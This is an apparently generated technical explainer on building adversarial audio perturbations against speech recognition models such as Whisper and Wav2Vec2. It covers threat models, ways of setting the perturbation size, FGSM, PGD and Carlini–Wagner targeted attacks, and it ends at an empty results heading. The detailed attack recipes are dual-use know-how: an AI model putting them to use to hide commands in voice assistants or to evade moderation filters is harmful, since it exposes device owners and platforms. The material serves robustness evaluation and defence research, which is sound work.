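# Adversarial perturbations against speech recognition: constructing them, setting their size and measuring robustness

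## What an adversarial perturbation of speech is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. People use it to caption videos, take dictation, speak requests to phones and appliances, and search or screen more audio than anyone could listen to. An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that someone computes and adds to a recording so that an ASR model outputs the wrong words while a listener still hears the right ones. The recording is x, the perturbation is δ, and researchers call the sum x + δ an adversarial example.

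Unlike ordinary noise, an adversarial perturbation is computed to cause recognition errors. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared the two on Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech model. On read English, the largest version had a word error rate of 1.6% on clean recordings and 32.6% when white noise as strong as the speech was added. A perturbation with one hundredth of the speech's amplitude, computed separately for each recording, raised the error rate to 34.1%.

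Backdoors and ultrasonic attacks are related to adversarial perturbations but are separate subjects. An attacker plants a backdoor during training. An ultrasonic attack, such as *DolphinAttack* (2017), plays a command that people cannot hear at all, instead of altering a recording.

### From sound to text

An ASR model receives speech as a list of numbers called samples, usually 16,000 per second, so three seconds of speech is 48,000 samples. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses 16-bit samples, which are whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. An attacker can change each sample separately.

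Many models first convert the samples into spectral features. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper does this. Whisper takes overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and computes the logarithm of the sound's strength in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as listeners judge pitch. Later versions use 128 bands, according to *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to pick out one speaker among several. Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, which gives 3,000 windows, or frames. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the time axis, reduce these to 1,500, one for every 20 milliseconds.

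The encoder, a stack of transformer layers, then turns each frame into a vector that also depends on the sound before and after it. The decoder outputs the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already output.

Wav2Vec2, the other model family that recurs in this literature, takes the raw waveform as input instead of applying a fixed spectral step, and it has no decoder. In *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), seven convolutional layers learn features from the waveform and produce one vector for every 320 samples, again 20 milliseconds. A transformer encoder processes these vectors, and a single linear layer then computes a probability for every letter from each one.

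Both designs are differentiable end to end, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate how a tiny change in one sample would change the probabilities of the output text. Carlini and Wagner extended this calculation back through the spectral step, which earlier work had found difficult, so a spectral front end does not protect a model by itself.

### The two losses

A loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct transcript a lower probability. Training lowers it by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker adjusts the perturbation δ instead, either to raise the loss of the correct transcript or to lower the loss of some other sentence.

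Wav2Vec2 uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The difficulty that CTC addresses is timing: a training transcript gives the letters but not the moment at which each one occurs. The model therefore outputs one symbol per frame, from an alphabet that includes a word separator and a special blank, and two rules turn the frames into text. Merge identical neighbours, then delete the blanks. With a vertical bar for the separator and an underscore for the blank, as in Hugging Face's *CTC architectures*, a shortened run of frames might be

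`t t u _ r n n | i i t | o f _ f f`

which reduces to "turn it off". Without the last blank, the neighbouring f's would merge and the text would end in "of".

Many other alignments reduce to the same sentence. If the sentence lasts one second, or 50 frames, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ of them. CTC multiplies the frame probabilities along each alignment π and adds up the products:

P(y | x) = Σ over all π that reduce to y of Π over frames t of p(π_t | x)

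CTC loss = −log P(y | x)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that dynamic programming computes this enormous sum efficiently. They also note that the multiplication assumes that, given the audio, the symbol at one frame is independent of the symbols at all the others.

Whisper uses cross-entropy, token by token. Its decoder starts from a few marker tokens that give the language and the task, and then predicts the text. Long words can take several tokens; *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) gives "enjoyed" as "enjoy" plus "ed". Suppose "turn it off" takes three. Leaving out the term for the end-of-text marker, the loss is

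−log p(turn | x) − log p(it | turn, x) − log p(off | turn, it, x)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, 0.105 + 0.051 + 0.223, or about 0.38. If a perturbation lowers only the first probability, to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.88.

In training, each term is usually conditioned on the correct earlier tokens. In use, the decoder conditions on its own earlier output, so one wrong word at the start can make the rest of the transcript wrong. CTC has no such feedback, and the two kinds of model fail differently under attack.

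### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the model's output with a reference transcript, using as few edits as possible, and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Suppose the reference is "turn it off" and the attacked model outputs "tur n it o ff". Two words are substitutions ("tur" for "turn", "o" for "off"), two are insertions ("n" and "ff"), and "it" is correct, so the WER is (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or 133%. If spaces count as characters, the output only adds two spaces to a reference of eleven characters, so the CER is 18%. A reader who saw only the WER would think the sentence was lost, but the output is still readable. The choice of measure also depends on the language. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*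 (2026) uses WER for English and CER for Chinese.

Word error rates (WER) above 100% are common in attack results. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) examined their causes in *TransferBreaker*. Their CTC models broke words into fragments. A three-word Polish phrase came out as five malformed pieces, a WER of 167%. Whisper tended to insert words, either by repeating text in a loop or by producing fluent text unrelated to the audio. It transcribed one Portuguese sentence, about a train arriving ten minutes late, as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. That output is shorter than the reference and shares no words with it, so its WER is exactly 100%, lower than that of the Polish fragments. It is arguably the worse failure, because nothing in the transcript shows that it is wrong. WER alone does not distinguish these cases, so an evaluator also has to read some of the transcripts.

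Formatting also affects WER. Radford and colleagues standardise spelling, contractions and punctuation before they compute it, and on several datasets this step alone cut the rate by up to half. Evaluations that use different text normalisers are therefore not comparable. A WER under attack is also hard to interpret without the WER on unperturbed audio, which Jurafsky and Martin report as around 2% for English audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

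### Who attacks, and with what

A threat model describes the attacker's goal and capabilities. For speech, it consists of four choices, and a robustness figure means little unless all four are stated.

Attacks differ first in their goal. In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript will do. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to filter out hateful speech, where an uploader can get past the filter by spoiling the transcript. In a targeted attack, the model must output a particular sentence, such as a command to a voice assistant. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) lists what such a command might do, including posting the owner's location and opening a web page that installs malware. Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as a success only if the output matches the chosen sentence exactly, so success rate is the natural measure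 for targeted attacks, and WER is used for untargeted ones.

Researchers have disagreed about whether untargeted attacks are worth studying. Carlini and Wagner thought them mostly uninteresting, since making a model misspell "sentence" does little for an adversary, and Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) took the same view in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. That view became hard to defend after later results such as those of Nafez and colleagues, whose untargeted perturbations raised the average word error rate of models fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from 16.4% to 92.6%, leaving very little text usable for search or moderation. They also point out that a model that kept the correct transcript under every allowed perturbation would be safe from targeted attacks too. The untargeted test is stricter for a defender, because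 a model that resists targeted attacks may still produce wrong transcripts.

The second choice is how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can compute gradients through the model. A developer auditing a model before release has this access, as does anyone who downloads Whisper. With black-box access, the attacker cannot compute those gradients, as with a company's private system for monitoring calls, but may still be able to query the model. The black-box attackers in *Hidden Voice Commands* could submit audio to the target and receive its output. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the attacker never queries the target and computes everything on a public substitute, called the surrogate. Nafez and colleagues also allow no queries, but their targets are derived from public models to which the attacker has full access. The rise to 92.6% came under those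 conditions, so a company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret should not rely on that secrecy for protection.

Third, the altered audio may reach the model as a digital file or through a loudspeaker. Someone uploading a podcast controls every sample the model receives. When a command is hidden in a video playing near a phone, the room changes the sound before it reaches the microphone. Olivier and Raj state that their attacks are digital.

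The last choice is whether to make a perturbation for one recording or for many. Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to compute an untargeted perturbation for a typical utterance against a mid-sized Whisper model, and about 25 minutes for a targeted one. That is fast enough for a file to be uploaded the next day but too slow for live speech. *DUAP* (2026), a study of attacks on voice control systems, gives this computing time as the reason researchers turned to universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once and can add to any speech.

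The clearest protective use is also live. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* opens with an imagined device that buzzes quietly in the corner of a room and keeps eavesdroppers from transcribing the conversation. Such a device would need a perturbation that is universal, works through a loudspeaker and fools a model its owner has never seen, which are the harder options on three of the four choices. Protecting a recording before publication is much easier. Carlini and Wagner could make their model output nothing by choosing silence as the target.

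### From hidden commands to large pretrained models

The first attacks synthesised new sounds instead of altering existing speech. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked whether attackers could exploit the differences between human and machine speech recognition. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues played garbled commands to two smartphones from about three metres away. The phones accepted the garbled "OK Google" in 95% of trials, while only 22% of human transcriptions were correct. For "call 911", the figures were 40% for the phones and 94% for people. Even when the attack worked, listeners heard a strange noise rather than innocent speech. Other work in 2017, described by Qin and colleagues, altered real recordings but produced only arbitrary errors. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner altered real recordings to produce transcriptions they had chosen. They picked ten wrong sentences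 for each of 100 recordings and made DeepSpeech, a CTC model in Mozilla's implementation, output every one exactly. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 decibels below that of the speech. The attack assumed white-box access to the model and audio supplied as a digital file.

Much of the later work tried to overcome those limits. By 2019 Qin and colleagues had hidden full-sentence attacks beneath the sounds already in a recording and, separately, made attacks that still worked in simulated rooms, this time using an encoder-decoder model and a cross-entropy loss. Baevski and colleagues then pretrained models on as much as 53,200 hours of unlabelled speech, and Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, after which it coped well with noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj showed that this robustness did not extend to computed perturbations. Their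 targeted attack succeeded on between 53% and 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. Attacks published in 2026, including work by Nafez and colleagues, also affect private models derived from these public ones. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) attacks a pretrained model with audio played through a loudspeaker, as the first hidden-command attacks did.

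## Setting the size of the perturbation

An attack needs a size limit, called the perturbation radius and written ε, because an attacker who could replace the whole recording could make any model output anything. The value of ε means little unless the measure of size is also given. Two papers with the same limit in decibels can allow perturbations that differ tenfold in amplitude if they measure size differently.

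### Norms and decibels

Two measures of size are common. For a perturbation of n samples,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L2 norm is computed over the whole signal, so it grows with duration as well as loudness, while the L∞ norm depends only on the largest sample. Under an L2 radius, an attacker can distribute a limited total energy over time in any way, whereas an L∞ radius puts the same cap on every sample. Dividing the L2 norm by √n, where n is the number of samples, gives the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, which measures the signal's average level regardless of its length.

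A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 samples. If the samples are scaled to lie between −1 and 1 (16-bit values divided by 32,768) and their RMS amplitude is 0.05, the recording's L2 norm is 0.05 × √160,000 = 20.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the speech with the perturbation in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller perturbation:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

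To turn a required SNR into a radius, divide both sides by 20 and raise 10 to the power of each:

10^(SNR/20) = ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

Solving for the norm of the perturbation gives the largest value it may have:

ε = ‖x‖₂ / 10^(SNR/20)

Olivier and Raj (2022) set their L2 radii this way in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. At 40 dB the divisor is 100, so in the ten-second example the perturbation's L2 norm can be at most 0.2.

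| SNR | L2 norm of δ | RMS amplitude of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| 35 dB | 0.36 | 0.0009 |
| 30 dB | 0.63 | 0.0016 |
| 27 dB | 0.89 | 0.0022 |
| 20 dB | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| 10 dB | 6.3 | 0.016 |

Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, and every 6 dB is roughly a factor of two. Even at 40 dB, the perturbation's RMS amplitude is about 16 steps of the 16-bit scale, so saving the audio as a 16-bit file does not round it away.

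### Why the radius should follow the recording

If an evaluator uses an L2 radius of 0.2 for every file, the signal-to-noise ratio in the example is 40 dB. Recording the same speech at a fifth of the volume reduces its norm to 4 and the ratio to 26 dB. A 2.5-second clip at the original volume has a norm of 10, which gives 34 dB. A fixed radius therefore tests quiet or short recordings more harshly, and a model could look weak on one speaker only because that speaker sat further from the microphone.

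A fixed L∞ radius removes the effect of an utterance's duration but not of its loudness. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, therefore set an SNR threshold and derived a separate L∞ bound from it for each utterance. They also note that a perturbation's L2 norm grows with the utterance's length, while SNR does not.

A weakness of SNR is that it averages over the whole file. A door slam in the middle of a recording raises ‖x‖₂, which lets the attacker add a larger perturbation to the speech before and after it. A fixed radius is also more natural for an attacker who adds a prepared sound to live speech and cannot know how loud the speaker will be. The relative radius is fairer for recordings attacked one at a time.

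### A cap on the samples does not fix the SNR

An L∞ radius sets only a lower limit on the SNR. The perturbation has its greatest possible L2 norm, ε√n, when every sample sits at the cap, so

SNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(RMS amplitude of x / ε)

With ε = 0.005, the perturbation in the ten-second example can have an L2 norm of at most 0.005 × 400 = 2, which gives an SNR of 20 dB. The SNR is higher if most of the perturbation's samples stay well below 0.005.

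A perturbation with an RMS amplitude of about 0.0006, an eighth of the cap, stays within the same radius and has an SNR of 38 dB. A reader who calculated the SNR from ε and the loudness of the speech would overestimate the perturbation's amplitude by a factor of eight.

The evaluator therefore has to measure the achieved SNR after any clipping or saving. This means subtracting the original recording from the audio that the model received, computing the SNR for each file, and reporting the spread as well as the average, since an average of 38 dB could come from files at 28 and 48 dB.

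L2 attacks need the same check. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) rescale each adversarial perturbation after the last optimisation step to use the whole L2 budget, then clip the audio to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping cannot enlarge a perturbation when the original recording is already within that range, so the achieved SNR here is equal to the target or slightly above it.

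Their comparison with Gaussian noise is less exact. They draw noise with an RMS amplitude of 0.01 and scale it down if it exceeds the budget, but they never scale it up. In the ten-second example, noise of that amplitude is at 14 dB. They would reduce it to the right level for targets of 20, 30 and 40 dB, but it would stay at 14 dB for targets of 10 and 0 dB. At a nominal 0 dB, the adversarial perturbation would then have five times the amplitude of the noise it is compared with, and some of the difference in their effects would come from size alone.

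Some attacks have no fixed radius. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen sentence, so the SNR is a result of the experiment rather than a setting. When Olivier and Raj ran it on seven models, the average SNR for each model ranged from 14 dB to 40 dB. A success rate from such an attack is hard to interpret without the SNR.

### One decibel figure, several definitions

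Papers that state the radius in decibels don't all define it the same way. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 114 difficult listening conditions, uses a different definition for each of two attacks. For perturbations computed separately for each recording, it uses the L2 conversion above, which at 27 dB would give the example a radius of 0.89.

Nafez and colleagues also work at 27 dB, but they turn it into an L∞ cap. They start from the mean power P(x), which is the average of the squared samples:

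‖δ‖∞ ≤ √(P(x) / 10^(27/10))

The exponent has a denominator of 10 here, rather than 20 as in the earlier formula, because power is the square of amplitude. Taking the square root halves the exponent, so the cap is the RMS amplitude of the speech divided by 10^(27/20), or 0.0022 in the example. The SNR is exactly 27 dB if every sample of the perturbation reaches the cap, and higher otherwise.

This cap is stricter than the L2 radius for the same SNR, so a model tested at 27 dB faces a narrower range of perturbations under the cap. Under the L2 radius, an attacker could put the entire budget of 0.89 into one tenth of a second, or 1,600 samples. The perturbation would have an amplitude of 0.022 there, ten times the cap that Nafez and colleagues allow. If the speech in that interval were at its average level, the SNR there would be 7 dB, while the SNR for the whole file would still be 27 dB.

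For their universal attack, Shah and colleagues use an L∞ radius based on peaks. They divide the largest sample of each development recording by 10^(SNR/20) and average the results:

ε = average of ‖x‖∞ / 10^(SNR/20)

Speech peaks far above its RMS amplitude. Suppose that the largest sample in the example is 0.5, ten times the RMS amplitude, and that the development recordings have the same peak on average. A nominal 27 dB then gives a cap of 0.022. A perturbation with every sample at the cap in magnitude would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 7 dB, which is 20 dB below the nominal figure.

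| Definition, applied at 27 dB | Radius in the example | Lowest SNR it allows |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm from SNR (Shah and colleagues, one recording at a time) | 0.89 | 27 dB |
| L∞ norm from mean power (Nafez and colleagues) | 0.0022 | 27 dB |
| L∞ norm from peak amplitude (Shah and colleagues, universal attack, during the search) | 0.022 | 7 dB |

The peak-based radius applies only during the search for the universal perturbation. Shah and colleagues then rescale the finished perturbation for each test recording so that the test audio has the stated SNR. The perturbation used in the test may therefore be much weaker than the one that worked during the search. The rescaling also adjusts the perturbation to the loudness of each recording, which an attacker playing one prepared sound over live speech could not do.

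Carlini and Wagner's average of 31 dB is a ratio of peaks. In the example, where the speech peaks at 0.5, a perturbation 31 dB lower would peak at 0.014. If it stayed at that amplitude throughout, the SNR would be only 11 dB. Olivier and Raj nevertheless cite the attack's results as SNRs between 30 and 40 dB in the 2021 paper.

Some papers instead use segmental SNR, the average of the SNRs of many short stretches of the file, which gives pauses as much weight as speech. If speech fills half of the ten seconds and the other half is background sound at a hundredth of the speech's amplitude, a steady hiss with an SNR of 27 dB over the whole file has an SNR of 30 dB during the speech and −10 dB during the pauses. The segmental SNR is therefore 10 dB. *Precision Varying Prediction*, a defence that varies a model's numerical precision, gives segmental SNRs for its audio examples. Three perturbations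 made with Carlini and Wagner's method are at 24.5, 22.0 and 8.9 dB. Converting these values to ordinary SNR requires the recordings, so they are not directly comparable with another paper's 27 dB.

### What counts as small

The usual rules of thumb come from Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison of architectures. They take about 20 dB as the point where noise does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as an estimate of "imperceptible". They call both thresholds approximate because norms do not match human hearing well. In their 2022 study of Whisper, they describe perturbations at 35 to 45 dB as very small.

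Evaluations cover a wider range. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, from the documentation of a robustness-testing toolkit, uses budgets of 20, 30 and 40 dB. Shah and colleagues also use 10 dB, and Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues go down to 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the speech. Even at 10 dB, the perturbation has about a third of the speech's amplitude and is not hidden. Such levels are still useful for finding where a model breaks down, but error rates measured there are weak evidence about covert attacks. A single radius gives only one point on a curve, so it is better to test several. Nafez and colleagues test five levels from 17 to 37 dB, around their main test at 27 dB.

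Nafez and colleagues also estimated how their perturbations would sound, using about four hours of Polish speech attacked at 27 dB. The speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, a standard measure of intelligibility, and 3.0 on PESQ, which predicts how listeners would rate sound quality on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5. Nafez and colleagues describe the PESQ score as fair to good and attribute the loss of quality mainly to a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible between words. Both scores are software estimates, so they don't show whether a person would notice the hiss. On this evidence, speech attacked at 27 dB is still easy to follow, but Nafez and colleagues are generous in calling the perturbations "nearly imperceptible".

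A radius limits the norm of a perturbation, but two perturbations with the same norm can sound entirely different. At 40 dB, which is imperceptible by the rules of thumb, the example allows an L2 norm of 0.2. The attacker could spread that over ten seconds as a hiss with an amplitude of 0.0005, or put it all into one sample of 0.2, four times the RMS amplitude of the speech. In a quiet pause, that sample would sound like a click. An L∞ cap prevents the click but allows hiss at full strength in the pauses, where there is no speech to mask it. Reverberation has the opposite problem, because it changes nearly every sample and so has a poor SNR even in rooms where people understand each other easily.

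Attacks that model human hearing confirm that the size of a perturbation does not always determine how audible it is. Olivier and Raj observed in 2021 that the attack by Qin and colleagues changes how listeners perceive the perturbation under a fixed budget but does not make it smaller. When they ran the attack a year later, its SNR was within 3 dB of the SNR for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

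## Computing the perturbation with access to the model

With white-box access, computing an untargeted perturbation is an ordinary optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

as large as possible, where y is the correct transcript and L is the training loss: CTC for Wav2Vec2, cross-entropy for Whisper. The attacker's main tool is the gradient of this loss with respect to the waveform, written g. It has one entry per sample, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss would rise if sample i rose slightly.

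### One step along the gradient

For a very small perturbation, the loss changes almost linearly:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Under an L∞ radius, the sum is largest when every sample moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, so δ = ε · sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Under an L2 radius, the sum is largest when δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which moves samples with gradients of larger magnitude further.

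The same formula explains why noise does much less damage. With FGSM, the change to every sample raises the loss, by ε · Σ|gᵢ| in total. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the loss typically changes by only ε · √(Σgᵢ²). The first figure would be 400 times the second if all 160,000 samples of a ten-second recording were equally sensitive, but real samples differ in sensitivity, so the ratio is smaller.

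A single step takes little computation, but the linear approximation it relies on soon becomes inaccurate. When Carlini and Wagner moved a recording along the sign of the gradient towards a chosen sentence, the loss at first fell faster than it did on the way to a known adversarial example. It then levelled off far above the value at which DeepSpeech would output the sentence. They concluded that single-step methods fail for targeted attacks, though FGSM could still cause arbitrary errors.

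*Decoding Deception* (G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) tests FGSM as an untargeted attack that takes less than ten seconds per recording. On the smallest Whisper model, the attack raised the word error rate from 5.60% to only 5.66% at a reported 35 dB, and to 10.3% at 25 dB. It perturbs Whisper's spectral features, so these decibel figures are not comparable with those of waveform attacks.

They also attack the waveform of a Wav2Vec model and report a WER of 31.4% at an SNR of 26 dB. That SNR is doubtful. The norm of a sign step is proportional to ε, so increasing ε from 0.001 to 0.06 must lower the SNR by about 36 dB, but in their results it falls by only 20 dB. In the paper's data-poisoning experiments, which use the same kind of step, they report the same WER at an SNR of 6 dB, which is consistent with this calculation. At 6 dB the perturbation has half the amplitude of the speech. Withstanding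 FGSM at inaudible levels is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones and computes a new gradient each time. The attacker starts from δ = 0, or from random values inside the radius, and repeats the following:

1. Run the model on x + δ and compute the loss of the correct transcript.
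2. Compute the gradient g with respect to the waveform.
3. Take a step of size α. Under L∞, add α · sign(g) to δ. Under L2, add α · g / ‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ back inside the radius. Under L∞, set any sample above ε to ε and any sample below −ε to −ε. Under L2, if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, multiply the whole perturbation by ε / ‖δ‖₂.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid range of the audio, usually −1 to 1.

The L2 projection scales the whole perturbation, while the L∞ projection changes only the samples that exceed the radius. Suppose the L2 radius for the ten-second recording is 0.2 and a step takes the norm of δ to 0.21. The projection then multiplies every sample of δ by 0.952. Even samples that the step barely changed lose nearly 5% of their amplitude, and over many steps the perturbation's energy moves to wherever it raises the loss most. Under an L∞ radius of 0.005, a sample that steps from 0.00495 to 0.00508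 returns to 0.005, and samples within the radius do not change.

The step size has to suit the number of steps. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) gives a complete L∞ recipe with a random start. The last column below is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, which under L∞ is the furthest any sample can move.

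| Attack | Steps | Step size | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier and Raj, Whisper, L2 | 200 | ε/10 | 20ε |
| Prescott and colleagues, L∞ | 100 | ε/40 | 2.5ε |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, L∞ | 50 | ε/25 | 2ε |

A sample that starts at −ε and does the most harm at +ε has to move 2ε. In the last of these attacks, it gets there only if its gradient never changes sign. If the steps add up to less than ε, even a sample that starts from zero cannot reach ±ε, so the attack leaves part of the allowed range unused and the model looks more robust than it is. Steps that are too large make samples jump back and forth across the best value. Nafez and colleagues deal with this by halving the step size whenever the loss has not improved for ten steps.

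They also use momentum, which means each step follows a running sum of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares PGD with and without momentum, using the same radius, step size and 50 steps for both. Plain PGD raised the WER of Whisper-small from 4.8% to 61.1%, and the momentum version raised it to 77.7%. The momentum version also sounded worse. It scored 2.5 on NISQA, an automatic estimate of speech quality on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for plain PGD and 3.7 for the clean speech. Momentum probably pushed more samples to the limit set by the radius, which may explain part of its advantage.

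Running plain PGD for more steps does not reliably substitute for improving the algorithm. Nafez and colleagues compared 1,000 steps of plain PGD with 50 steps of their own version on a Whisper model that they had trained to resist attacks. Plain PGD gave a higher WER for Portuguese (25.3% against 21.7%) but a lower one for Polish (22.5% against 24.2%). However, they computed the perturbations on one model and tested them on another, and extra steps may fit a perturbation too closely to the first model. For a white-box test, it is safer to plot the loss against the step number and continue until the loss flattens.

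### What the loss leaves out

For Whisper, Prescott and colleagues use teacher forcing, where the decoder is given the correct earlier tokens, as in training. One pass through the model then gives the loss for the whole transcript. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the loss for the feature-based attack leaves out the language and task tokens, so it covers only the words.

Cross-entropy and CTC loss both differ from the WER. The loss on a single token has no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep raising the loss by making an already misrecognised word even less likely while the next word stays correct. An attacker can partly correct for this by transcribing the audio with intermediate perturbations added and keeping the most harmful perturbation. Nafez and colleagues do this in one of their comparison attacks, selecting the perturbation with the highest WER.

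Prescott and colleagues ran their method on 1,000 recordings of read English and, as a control, added uniform random noise with the same cap. They first scaled each recording so that its largest sample was 1. If that peak is ten times the RMS amplitude, as in the earlier example, a cap of 0.001 guarantees an SNR of at least 40 dB, and a cap of 0.02 guarantees at least 14 dB.

| ε | Whisper base, noise | Whisper base, PGD | wav2vec 2.0 base, noise | wav2vec 2.0 base, PGD |
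|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.3% | – | 3.9% | – |
| 0.0001 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 82.1% | 4.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

The comparison slightly favours PGD, because uniform noise between −ε and ε has an RMS amplitude of only 0.58ε, whereas a perturbation with most of its samples at the cap comes close to ε. Comparing noise at ε = 0.02 with the PGD perturbation at ε = 0.01 removes this advantage, since the noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.0115 and the perturbation's cannot exceed 0.01. Whisper's WER was 6.1% with the noise and 82.1% with the perturbation.

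### Reaching a chosen sentence

PGD can also run in the other direction, lowering the loss on a sentence the attacker has chosen. G and colleagues did this with 350 steps against Distil-Whisper large-v3, a compressed version of a large Whisper model. Their examples range from about 15 to 31 dB. The quietest perturbation only had to change one emergency number into another. In some of the harder examples, the output resembles a command but isn't quite one.

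Carlini and Wagner designed the attack that became the standard for this task. They wanted the smallest perturbation for which the model outputs exactly the target sentence t. That condition is either met or not, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with the CTC loss of the target, and minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ no higher than a cap τ

The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters relative to keeping the perturbation small. The cap starts high, where success is easy. Each time the model outputs the target, the attack lowers the cap and continues from the current perturbation, until it finds no further solution. The objective uses the squared L2 norm because minimising the peak directly tends to make the optimisation oscillate. The optimiser, Adam, adapts the step for each sample and ran for up to 5,000 steps.

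The attack always succeeded on DeepSpeech, with 95% of the perturbations peaking between 15 and 45 dB below the speech. Each additional character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Longer recordings seemed easier to attack, which Carlini and Wagner attribute partly to how easily sounds can be silenced. A perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech was enough to make the model output nothing, so an attacker with a long recording can silence the unwanted sounds and adapt the rest. Starting from classical music was harder. It took 20,000 steps, and the perturbations peaked on average only 20 dB below the music.

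CTC loss is a wasteful guide for this purpose. Suppose that the target is "turn it off" and the model already outputs "turn it of". The loss still falls if "turn" becomes more certain, so the optimiser spends some of the perturbation on letters that are already right. The improved version uses a loss that counts a frame only while a wrong symbol leads there:

ℓ = max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the target symbol, 0)

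The original paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise successful perturbations. This loss requires a target symbol for every frame, so Carlini and Wagner first ran the CTC attack, took the alignment from its solution, and then refined the perturbation with the new loss. They also gave each frame its own constant c, since some characters are harder to produce than others. The average peak ratio improved from 31 to 38 dB.

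However, the refined perturbations were guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding, which takes the top symbol in every frame. With beam search, which compares many alignments, the output often came close to the target without matching it. A success rate therefore applies only to the decoder used in the test.

### Adapting the attack to Whisper

Olivier and Raj found in 2022 that the unmodified attack had trouble with Whisper, and they adapted it. They minimise

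L(x + δ, t) + c · ‖δ‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here c multiplies the size penalty, whereas in Carlini and Wagner's formula it multiplies the loss, so copying a value of c from one implementation to the other reverses its effect. The value of c was 0.25 for the tiny and base models and 1 for the larger ones.

The radius starts at 0.1, which corresponds to about 15 dB on average. Whenever Whisper outputs the target, the attack multiplies the radius by 0.7, at most eight times:

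0.1 → 0.07 → 0.049 → 0.034 → 0.024 → 0.017 → 0.012 → 0.0082 → 0.0058

Each reduction lowers the radius by 3.1 dB, so all eight lower it by about 25 dB. If the perturbation shrinks in proportion to the radius, the SNR ends near 40 dB. Olivier and Raj give 45 dB as the most the schedule can reach, and the size penalty would have to account for the difference. The whole run is limited to 2,000 steps, so if the first success on a recording comes at step 1,500, only 500 steps remain for making the perturbation quieter. The final SNR therefore depends on the step limit as well as on the model.

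The other change concerns the first token of the target, which was particularly hard to obtain. For a target of N tokens with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, the modified loss is

L = [(1 + λ)ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N] / (N + λ)

With λ = 1, the value they used, the first token counts twice, so its share of the loss in a six-token target rises from 17% to 29%. This probably helps because the attack uses teacher forcing. The decoder predicts the second token as if the first were already correct, so the average loss can be low while the first token is still wrong. In actual use, that wrong token can make the rest of the output wrong.

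### The 2022 results on Whisper

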